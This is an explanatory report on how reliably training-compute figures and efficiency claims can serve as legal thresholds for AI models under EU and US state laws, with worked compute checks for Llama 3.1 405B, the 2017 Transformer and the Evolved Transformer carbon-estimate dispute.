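# Reliability of reported training compute and efficiency claims as a basis for regulatory thresholds

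## Training compute, the laws that use it, and where the figures come from

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models to regulate. A company takes on legal duties if training its model took more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. Companies calculate the figures that the laws rely on, and outsiders estimate many of the figures that the public sees. How safely a threshold can rely on these figures depends on how large their errors are and who can check them.

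A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the parameters determine which token the model predicts next. The parameters start out more or less random. During training, the computer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, which researchers call the loss. For large models, this process repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers call this long first phase pre-training. Afterwards they usually fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of examples or rewarding it for good answers.

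Training an AI model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is counted in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, one of the thresholds in European law. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, counts them as two, according to its methods guide, *Estimation*. Overlooking this difference introduces an error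 of a factor of two.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, says compute is appealing as a regulatory measure because it is "easy to count and hard to fake". Its appeal also rests on scaling laws, which are formulas researchers have fitted to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. More compute brings a lower loss, which tends to bring greater capability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, show this pattern across 231 language models, but add that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

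The other attraction of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because by then they must have settled the model's size, gathered the data and secured the chips. Capability tests need a trained model, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a covered model every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies.

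Training compute does not directly measure how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call it an imperfect proxy and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. They note that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, yet fine-tuning usually uses around 1% as much compute as pre-training. They would count only pre-training compute, because the known scaling laws describe only pre-training. The EU and California also count fine-tuning.

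### Two ways to calculate it

The first method, the operation count, starts from the model. Take a single parameter. When a token passes through the model, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. This is the forward pass, in which the model produces its prediction, and it costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass then works out how the parameters should change. It needs two calculations of the same multiply-and-add kind for each parameter: one carries the error back to the preceding layer, the other finds how the error would respond to a change in the parameter itself. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore

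C ≈ 6 × N × D

Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP per token, instead of 6, for each parameter that a developer freezes. This fits the derivation above, because training passes through frozen parameters without changing them and so skips the last of these calculations.

In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token, so N is the total number of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for one token.

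Training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^23, FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, would need the same compute for the same data. An outsider who knew only the total parameter count would calculate 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the correct figure.

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly part of the computation that relates each token to the others in the passage. That computation grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues consider the formula good enough for current practice, but recommend a more detailed one if developers start training mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

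The second method, the hardware-based estimate, starts from the machines. A chip's peak speed multiplied by the running time gives the most that the chip could have done. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the most that the whole cluster could have done, and a last factor reduces this to what it did:

C = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips fall short of this peak because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations cannot begin until others finish. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60%.

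Suppose the same company trained its 10-billion-parameter model on 100 chips for 35 days, or about 3.02 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and utilization was 40%. Training compute was therefore 100 × 3.02 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the operation count. An outsider who knew everything except the utilization would have to guess it. A guess of 30% gives an estimate of 9.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and a guess of 50% gives 1.5 × 10^23. One of the EU's thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, lies between these estimates.

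Compute estimates based on a chip's peak speed can also be wrong because that speed depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits per value typically doubles the operations a chip can perform each second. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported running one chip for one week but did not report the numerical precision. The precision assumed could alone change the estimate by a factor of four.

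The better method depends on who is calculating. For its database, Epoch AI prefers the operation count when the details are available, since the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. It covers all the computation the chips did, even when the training procedure is unusual, and it reveals less about a model's design and data, which companies guard. They report that the two methods typically agree, differing by a factor of two at most, even when some of the inputs are guesses. That is precise enough for a model far from any threshold, but a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could fall on either side of 10^25.

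### The thresholds

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the higher from the AI Act itself, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. California, New York and Illinois share a single threshold, higher than both of the EU's. Rijo reports the figure for New York's amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois figure comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill as the state Senate passed it. California's law is already in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to two law-firm briefings, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

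| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What it decides | Who supplies the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Whether a model that generates language, or images or video from text, probably counts as "general-purpose" | The provider estimates it and documents it for the EU's AI Office, which can ask to see it |
| EU, AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Whether the law presumes "high impact capabilities" and hence systemic risk | The provider estimates it and notifies the Commission |
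| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Whether a model is a "frontier model" | The developer, for its own use |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | The same | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | The same | The developer, for its own use |

In every row, the compute figure originates with the company that the law would regulate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the 10^25 threshold, or once it becomes clear that it will. The guidelines accept an estimate within a 30% margin of error. California requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, covering items such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but the list in AGORA's text doesn't include a compute figure. Illinois will require the largest developers to file a yearly disclosure statement, which in the Senate's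 version covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not compute.

The legal effect of the compute figure also differs by jurisdiction. The EU's lower threshold is only indicative. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The higher threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. These provisions give the EU some chance of correcting for a wrong figure. In California and Illinois, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or less is not one, whatever it can do. Commentators already disagree about which well-known models fall below that threshold.

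A threshold in FLOP applies to the product of model size and training data, so it can oddly include a small model and exclude a larger one. The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the amount typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large data set. Among the unnamed models it examined, one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

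### Where the figures come from

A reported figure is one the developer states. It is based on the best information, because the developer knows the number of tokens and has its own chip logs. But the developer still calculates it with one of the two formulas, and Erben and colleagues stress that both give approximations. They also note that few developers report training compute, and that those who do often don't say how they calculated it.

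When a developer doesn't disclose a model's total training compute, outsiders can estimate it from other figures if the developer has published them. A technical paper may give the number of parameters and training tokens, or the documentation published with the model may give the chips used and the training time. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many of these figures are missing and how widely the missing ones could vary.

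When a developer discloses almost nothing, outsiders have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence, such as press reports about the company's chips or the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. To estimate compute from benchmark scores, Epoch AI collects models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's scores. This method overestimates compute when a developer has better data or a better training method, because its model gets more capability from each operation. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. The method also poses a problem for regulators, because it infers compute from capability, while the law uses compute as a stand-in for capability.

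Epoch AI gives its training compute figures a 90% confidence range, which is within a factor of 3 for those rated "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". Reported totals are rated "Confident", as are reconstructions in which only the utilization is a guess. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) is rated "Speculative" because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. These ranges are wide relative to the legal thresholds. A "Confident" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has a range of 10^25 to 9 × 10^25, which only just fits between the European and American thresholds. A "Likely" estimate of the same size has a range of 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, which includes both thresholds.

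### How claims reach the law

Machine learning papers also contain efficiency claims, which state that a new method reaches the same result as an existing one, the baseline, with less training compute. If the baseline needs 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new method needs 5 × 10^22, the new method halves the compute. Researchers also express this as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the baseline's compute would have to grow to match the new method's result, which here is 2. An efficiency claim is a ratio of two compute figures, so an error in either one distorts it. A badly tuned baseline also exaggerates the saving.

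Compute figures determine whether a model is above or below a regulatory threshold, while efficiency claims serve as arguments for moving the threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary in light of technological developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Efficiency claims can also be raised in California's yearly review of its definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

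If better methods let a developer achieve with 5 × 10^24 FLOP what used to take 10^25, a threshold that stays at 10^25 will miss models as capable as those it once covered, and a regulator who wants to keep covering them has to halve it. Erben and colleagues accept this logic but weigh it against other considerations, including how many models a regulator has the staff to assess, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. The Commission has so far left it unchanged. Erben and colleagues also concede that measuring efficiency gains by experiment at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so the evidence for moving a threshold has to come largely from smaller experiments and comparisons of published models. An error in that evidence can do more damage than an error in one model's compute figure, because a misplaced threshold is wrong for every model near it.

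## Llama 3.1 405B: a training run whose compute can be checked two ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 and published enough about the training run for an outsider to calculate the compute by both methods. The technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the chips and their utilization. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a fact sheet that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family despite its title, gives the chip-hours. Meta also reports a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times the EU's higher threshold and well below the US threshold.

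### Counting the operations

Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, so all of its parameters count, and the formula gives

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

This is so close to Meta's total that Meta probably used the same formula. Researchers still rely on it; *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it to compare fifteen models.

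The computation that the formula leaves out, which relates tokens to one another, is part of a step called attention. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the operations layer by layer, and from its result one can work out how much is missing. The true cost per token is about

6 × N × (1 + s / 6h)

where s is the length of the passage in tokens and h is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on passages of 8,192 tokens. The correction is therefore one twelfth, or about 8%. Narrower models need a larger one. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares a detailed count with the simple formula for two earlier Meta models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and the detailed count comes out 12% and 13% higher.

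The chipmaker NVIDIA has published an itemized count of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B as part of a speed test. It comes to 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for each passage of 8,192 tokens, or 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for 15.6 trillion tokens. This result is about 1% too high because NVIDIA's calculation uses 16 for the number of key-value heads, a design setting that Meta's paper gives as 8.

Towards the end of training, Meta lengthened the training sequences in six stages to about 131,000 tokens, using roughly 800 billion tokens across the stages. At the full length, the compute per token is more than double what the simple formula gives. Erben and colleagues include this extra compute in a more detailed count and get 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The simple formula's total is about 6% lower.

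That detailed figure depends on whether the count includes every pair of tokens in a passage. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so about half of the pairs contribute nothing. Leaving those pairs out, and assuming that 5% of the tokens came in full-length passages, reproduces the 4.06 × 10^25 almost exactly. Including them would give about 4.3 × 10^25. It is also not entirely clear from Meta's wording whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion. If they don't, the simple count rises to 4.0 × 10^25.

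A developer can settle most such questions by publishing its calculation. *Apertus* (2025), the paper on an open model with 70 billion parameters, includes the short script used to calculate its figure of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Counting the chip-hours

According to Meta, training the 405B model took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which is 1.11 × 10^11 seconds. Meta measured utilization in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It achieved 43% of that peak on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on the longest passages. Taking the middle value,

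1.11 × 10^11 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

At 38% utilization the result is 4.2 × 10^25, and at 43% it is 4.7 × 10^25. The hardware-based estimate is 10 to 25% higher than the simple operation count, a difference that would fit within the EU's 30% margin.

The two methods are less independent than they look, because the utilization figure also depends on an operation count. In the usual calculation, which NVIDIA describes, the operations the model needs for one passage are multiplied by the number of passages in a training step, then divided by the step's duration, the number of chips and the peak speed of each chip. If a developer counted too many operations per token, both estimates would be too high by the same proportion and would still agree. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether the chip-hours are plausible for the number of tokens. That is still useful to a regulator,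 because a developer that left out a third of its tokens would have trouble explaining the chip-hours.

Attention accounts for part of the remaining gap, raising the operation count to 4.06 × 10^25. The rest is probably time when the chips were not training at full speed. During one 54-day period Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, and a single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Meta reports that more than 90% of elapsed time was spent on useful training. If the 30.84 million hours include the lost time, and the loss was close to 10%, the middle estimate falls from 4.5 × 10^25 to 4.05 × 10^25, almost the same as the operation count with attention included.

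This explanation fits well, but the evidence for it isn't conclusive. Meta defines its hours only as the total chip time required for training, which could include or exclude idle time and may also cover some fine-tuning. It gives 90% as a lower limit, so the real loss may have been much smaller than 10%. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced the run's utilization by only about 1%. If that is right, any larger loss came mostly from maintenance, restarts and saving the model's state.

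### How correct data can give a wrong total

All of these figures lie between 3.8 and 4.7 × 10^25. Someone working from the same documents can still get a figure far outside that range by misreading one input or following a different counting convention.

| Slip | Effect on the estimate | Result for Llama 3.1 405B (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chip's peak speed for sparse matrices | Doubles it | 9.0 × 10^25 |
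| Assuming an 8-bit number format | Doubles it | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Counting a multiply-add as one operation | Halves it | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Adding recomputed activations | Adds up to a third | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| Using the hours for all three Llama 3.1 models | Adds 27% | 5.7 × 10^25 |

The sparse-matrix error is easy to make because the BF16 row of NVIDIA's H100 datasheet gives 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s, with an asterisk. In a footnote to an earlier version, NVIDIA (2024) explains that the listed speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it. An H100 can run twice as fast if the developer has set half of the model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Llama 3.1 and most large training runs do not use this feature.

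The same number, 1,979, is the H100's ordinary peak speed in FP8, an 8-bit format, so an outsider who wrongly assumed that Meta trained in FP8 would make an error of the same size. Assuming an older format, standard 32-bit arithmetic, would cause a larger error. The H100's listed speed for that format is only 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which would lower the estimate to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's higher threshold.

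Utilization also depends on the number format. When NVIDIA ran Llama 3.1 405B on 576 chips, a training step took 17.2 seconds in BF16 and 11.2 seconds in FP8. FP8 doubles the chip's peak speed, but training was only about 1.5 times as fast, so utilization fell from 56% to 43%. An outsider who applied the 56% to Meta's run because the model and chip were the same would estimate 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is too high, because Meta used up to 16,384 chips, and it is harder to keep that many busy.

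Counting a multiply-add as one operation instead of two changes the 6 in the formula to a 3. This does the most harm when someone mixes the two conventions, because chipmakers count two operations when they state peak speeds. A developer who calculated utilization from a one-operation count and a chipmaker's peak speed would report half the real figure.

Whether to count recomputed activations is more a matter of definition than of error. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses again. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them. Recomputing all of them requires an extra forward pass for each token, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter to the usual 6. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* includes this pass in its formula. The chips do perform the extra operations,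 but those operations don't improve the model. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data and truthfully report totals a third apart. Including the extra pass would be wrong for most of the Llama 3.1 run, when Meta trained on passages of 8,192 tokens without recomputing activations.

A journalist actually made the last mistake in the table. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 39.3 million chip-hours, which is Meta's total for the 8B, 70B and 405B models together. The same article gives the training data as 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta's paper gives that number as the optimal amount for a slightly smaller model, based on a scaling law.

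No single error in the table would change how the law applies to Llama 3.1 405B, because the model is far enough from both thresholds, but two combined could. Someone who used the sparse peak speed and guessed a utilization of 50%, the top of the usual range, would get 1.1 × 10^26 and place the model above the American threshold. For a model nearer a threshold, one error is enough. Doubling the Apertus figure, for example, gives 1.35 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Confusing total with active parameters would not affect the estimate for Llama 3.1, but it would multiply the count by about 30 for Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model in the *UberWeb* comparison.

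### The 2017 Transformer

The Transformer is the network design that Llama 3.1 and most other language models use. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it as a system for translation, and they reported 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the larger of their two models. They used the hardware method. Eight NVIDIA P100 chips ran for 3.5 days, or 302,400 seconds, and the researchers credited each chip with 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s:

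8 × 302,400 × 9.5 × 10^12 = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

Epoch AI uses the same model as a worked example of the operation count and gets 7.0 × 10^18, lower by a factor of 3.3.

Some of this difference comes from an error in Epoch AI's example. Epoch AI takes the input to each of the Transformer's 16 heads, the parallel units that perform attention, to be 64 numbers wide, but in Vaswani and colleagues' design it is 1,024. Correcting the width alone raises the count to 9.3 × 10^18. The short formula supports the higher figure, giving 9.6 × 10^18 for the paper's 213 million parameters, 300,000 training steps and 25,000 tokens per step.

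Each step processed about 25,000 tokens in the source language and another 25,000 in the target language. The model has two parts, one that reads the source sentence and one that writes the translation, and each token passes through only one of them. Putting all 50,000 tokens into the formula gives 1.9 × 10^19, which seems to confirm the published figure, but this counts nearly everything twice because it multiplies all the tokens by all the parameters.

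The remaining factor of about 2.4 probably comes from the chips' speed. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a P100 could sustain 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and they apply no further reduction for utilization. For the count of 9.6 × 10^18 to be right, each chip must have averaged about 4.0 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 42% of their value and an ordinary utilization rate. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 40% for models other than large language models, and 40% of the published figure is 9.2 × 10^18. The likeliest explanation is that 9.5 × 10^12 was closer to a peak speed than to a sustained one, although Vaswani and colleagues don't explain how they chose it.

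The overestimate probably mattered little in "Attention Is All You Need", which used the figure to show that the Transformer needed less compute than earlier translation systems. The paper estimated the compute for those systems in the same way, so an error that affected all the estimates similarly would largely cancel out in the comparison. It would not cancel out when a regulator compares a single figure with a fixed legal threshold.

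### How often the two methods agree

Sevilla and colleagues first reported in 2022 that the two methods agree within a factor of two. No developer had then published details of a training run above 10^25 FLOP, so their finding rests on smaller models. Erben and colleagues have since compared the methods on models in Epoch AI's database whose developers disclosed everything both calculations need, and again found similar results. The two studies are not fully independent, because Heim and Sevilla worked on both.

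Llama 3.1 405B extends the evidence to a model above the EU's higher threshold. Without Meta's utilization figures, an outsider could have used the 30% default that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for large language models and estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 13% below Meta's own total. The Transformer's published figure is outside the factor of two, but falls within it once the operation count is corrected and the hardware estimate includes a normal utilization rate.

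The comparison by Erben and colleagues can include only models whose developers published the inputs. Those developers let others check their arithmetic, and they may be more careful with it than developers who don't. The good agreement for their models is therefore weak evidence of how far off a guess might be when a developer keeps the token count and chip-hours secret.

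## The Evolved Transformer: an outside estimate that was 88 times too high

An outsider can start from correct published numbers and still get the compute badly wrong by misunderstanding what the developer trained. The best-known example is a 2019 estimate of carbon emissions. Emissions are calculated from chip-hours, so an error in the compute makes the emissions estimate wrong too.

### The search and the estimate

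In early 2019, Google researchers So, Liang and Le published *The Evolved Transformer*, which described an automated search for a better version of the Transformer. In this technique, called neural architecture search, a program proposes designs, trains each one and compares the results. Their program imitated evolution, starting from the original Transformer, making random changes to the better designs and discarding the worse ones.

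The search program tried 15,000 designs. Training all of them for 240,000 steps each, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters, would have taken 3.6 billion steps. The program stopped weak designs early, which reduced the total to 979 million. The winning design, the Evolved Transformer, matched the larger of the two original Transformers with 37.6% fewer parameters.

A few months later, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the cost of training several well-known language models. The three researchers worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and had no access to Google's records. They assumed that the search's 979 million steps ran at the same speed as the larger Transformer trained by Vaswani and colleagues, which needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100 chips. At that speed the search would take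 274,120 hours.

Strubell and colleagues multiplied the hours by the power the eight-chip machine drew, about 1,515 watts, and then by 1.58, because an average data centre uses 58% more electricity than its computers do, mainly for cooling. The result was 656,347 kilowatt-hours. At the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, that came to 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. They put the lifetime emissions of a car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, so their estimate for the search equalled the lifetime emissions of about five cars.

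### Where the factor of 88 came from

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., April 2021) put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes. The team of nine, mostly from Google, included all three designers of the search.

Google had a stake in the correction. A few months earlier, Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that the paper drew on the 2019 estimates. Fortune (2021) reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, co-wrote the correction, and that Gebru's supporters blamed him for her departure. The correction therefore deserves checking, and Patterson and colleagues published enough of their calculations to allow it.

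| Assumed in 2019 | What Google did | Overestimate | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens per step, on eight chips | 4,096 tokens per step, on one chip | 8 × | Compute |
| Models the size of the larger Transformer | Models the size of the smaller one | 2.33 × | Compute |
| P100 chips | Google's own TPU v2 chips | 3.3 × | Energy |
| Average data centre, with 58% overhead | Google's Georgia data centre, with 10% | 1.44 × | Energy |
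| Average American electricity | Electricity in Georgia | almost none | Emissions |

The compute errors multiply to 18.7. The energy differences multiply to about 4.7, which Patterson and colleagues round to 5. Before rounding, the two factors multiply to 88.

The factor of 8 is the easiest to miss. Vaswani and colleagues spread each step over eight chips. Google gave each candidate design one chip and one chip's share of the tokens, but kept the number of steps the same. Someone who knew only the number of steps could not tell how much work each step involved.

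The figure of 18.7 is a ratio of chip time. The error in FLOP was larger, because the bigger Transformer has 3.3 times as many parameters as the smaller one but takes a P100 only 2.33 times as long per step. The formula 6 × N × D gives 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP for the search that Strubell and colleagues assumed and 1.5 × 10^21 for the one that Google ran, a ratio of about 27. Both totals are below the EU's lower threshold, but an error of that size would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP appear to have used 2.7 × 10^25, well above the higher threshold.

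Patterson and colleagues calculated from the chips' measured speed and running time that the actual search used 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is nearly twice what the formula gives, so even the corrected compute is uncertain by about a factor of two, which is also the difference Erben and colleagues found between the methods.

P100s would have needed about 3.6 times as many chip-hours as the TPUs, though each TPU drew 208 watts, slightly more than the 189 assumed for a P100. That assumption was too low, because Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts per chip, including the surrounding equipment, when P100s trained the larger Transformer. With that value, Strubell and colleagues would have estimated about 440 tonnes.

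Whether the energy part of the estimate was an error depends on whether it is judged against a hypothetical search or Google's actual one. Strubell and colleagues labelled their figure as an estimate for P100 chips, and Patterson and colleagues accept that it described a hypothetical search on ordinary hardware in an average data centre. The correct figure for that search was 15.2 tonnes. The remaining drop to 3.2 tonnes comes from Google's better equipment.

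### What the original paper left unclear

"The Evolved Transformer" does disclose the size of the models in its search, but only in passing, in a remark that training a Transformer takes 10 hours "in the base size" on one TPU, "as we do in our search". "Base" is the name of the smaller Transformer. The number of tokens per chip appears elsewhere in the paper, in the description of the data sets.

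Researchers often run a search on a proxy task, a cheaper stand-in for the real one, but So and colleagues also reported in 2019 that they "could not find a proxy task that gave adequate signal" after trying less data and stopping the training early. A reader who took this wording at face value had good reason to expect full-size training. Two years later, Patterson and colleagues described the same search as using "a small *proxy task*", by which they meant the smaller model and the smaller batch of tokens. They concede that the necessary details were scattered over several subsections.

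Strubell and colleagues did use the 10-hour figure. Their table has a second row for the search, which gives 32,623 hours on a single TPU. The published inputs yield 32,633, the number Patterson and colleagues used in the correction, so one digit in the table is probably wrong. Google hadn't published how much power a TPU draws, so Strubell and colleagues left the emissions in that row blank. The row for P100s used the speed of the larger model, so the two rows described different searches, and only the mistaken P100 row had an emissions figure that people could quote.

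In their cost columns, Strubell and colleagues priced the search at $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs and at $943,000 to $3.2 million on P100s. The gap was a warning that the estimate could be wrong, but a reader could easily have attributed it to Google's better chips, and the paper describes TPUs as more cost-efficient for suitable work.

The correction therefore needed inside information for the chip's power draw and the data centre's carbon intensity, but not for the chip-hours, which an outsider could work out from the published paper. Google itself appears to have calculated the chip-hours from the published steps and speed rather than taken them from a log. Patterson and colleagues list 200 chips running for 6.8 days, whereas So and colleagues wrote that the main search used 270 workers, with one chip each in their usual setup. This difference doesn't affect the total chip-hours, since more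 chips would have finished sooner.

The 3.2 tonnes also cover only the main search. So and colleagues first tested their method in three smaller trials of about 422 million steps each, which together took about 1.27 billion steps, more than the main search. They also ran other searches for comparison. An estimate of the whole project's emissions would be several tonnes higher.

### Why the wrong figure kept circulating

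Strubell and colleagues had listed the search in a summary table under the heading "Training one model (GPU)". *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, reports that one of the 2019 authors posted a table with the five-cars estimate on Twitter, and news outlets picked it up. Many readers then took it for the emissions from training an ordinary model. The 2019 paper's estimate for training the smaller Transformer was 26 pounds of CO2 equivalent.

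A developer runs such a search once and can reuse the result many times. Google used the Evolved Transformer design for a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. Patterson (2022) explained in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* that training the Evolved Transformer itself took 120 TPU-hours, cost about $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms. Quoting 284 tonnes as the emissions from training that model therefore overstates them by a factor of about 120,000. Most of that factor comes from confusing a search with a single training run, a mistake Strubell and colleagues did not make in their calculation.

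Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that by 2022 more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 paper for the emissions of machine learning. Publications kept repeating its estimate after the correction. The book *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) gives the figure of 284 tonnes and questions the energy mix, but not the compute. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) repeat the figure in *Counting Carbon*, with the comparison to five cars. In 2025 Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 9 still claimed that training a language model emits as much as five cars. In their history of the claim, they explain how readers misused the estimate, but don't mention that Google had cut it by a factor of 88.

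This is partly because a correction appears as a separate paper, while the original stays online unchanged and researchers keep citing it. In slides, Patterson (2023) complained that there is "no good way to amend published papers with faulty numbers" and suggested that researchers check their results with the original authors before publishing.

The five-car estimate was far too high for the search it described, but the error has also become harder to recognise because models have grown. Meta reports emissions of 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, about 31 times the disputed estimate.

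### What each side concluded

Both sides wanted developers to disclose more. Strubell and colleagues asked authors in 2019 to report training time and computing resources, including a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as the number of operations. Patterson and colleagues agreed that authors should report training times and chip counts, and urged them to publish their energy use and emissions as well so that others wouldn't have to estimate them later. In their 2022 paper, they called the faulty estimates "understandable given the lack of access to internal information".

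In an undated Twitter thread, Strubell accepted that Google's figures were "technically more correct", but attributed this mainly to proprietary data and defended the estimate as reasonable for its time. Strubell also objected to senior Google researchers repeatedly raising the error in public, years after newer estimates had replaced the original. The breakdown supports the point about proprietary data only for the energy part of the error. The larger part came from the compute, for which the published paper contained the right inputs, though in a form that was easy to misread.

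The case gives regulators a reason to get figures from the developer, although the developer may have a stake in what they show. Patterson and colleagues wanted developers to publish enough detail about the final run for others to check it, but they acknowledged that their proposal would not let anyone verify a paper's claims about preliminary training.

They also disagreed with researchers who wanted to use FLOP to measure efficiency, because energy use does not closely follow the operation count. Moving data in and out of memory can take far more energy than the arithmetic. In one case they cite, an automated search found faster models that used 2.4 times as many FLOP. For the same reason, a regulator can't reliably estimate compute from reported energy without knowing which chips were used and how efficiently they ran.

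### Reporting since the correction

Google followed the advice in its next search of this kind. *Primer* (2021), with So as lead author, reports 2.06 tonnes for its search. The researchers estimated this by scaling the corrected figure of 3.2 tonnes by the chip-days used, the data centre's overhead and the carbon intensity of its electricity, so any error in that figure carries over.

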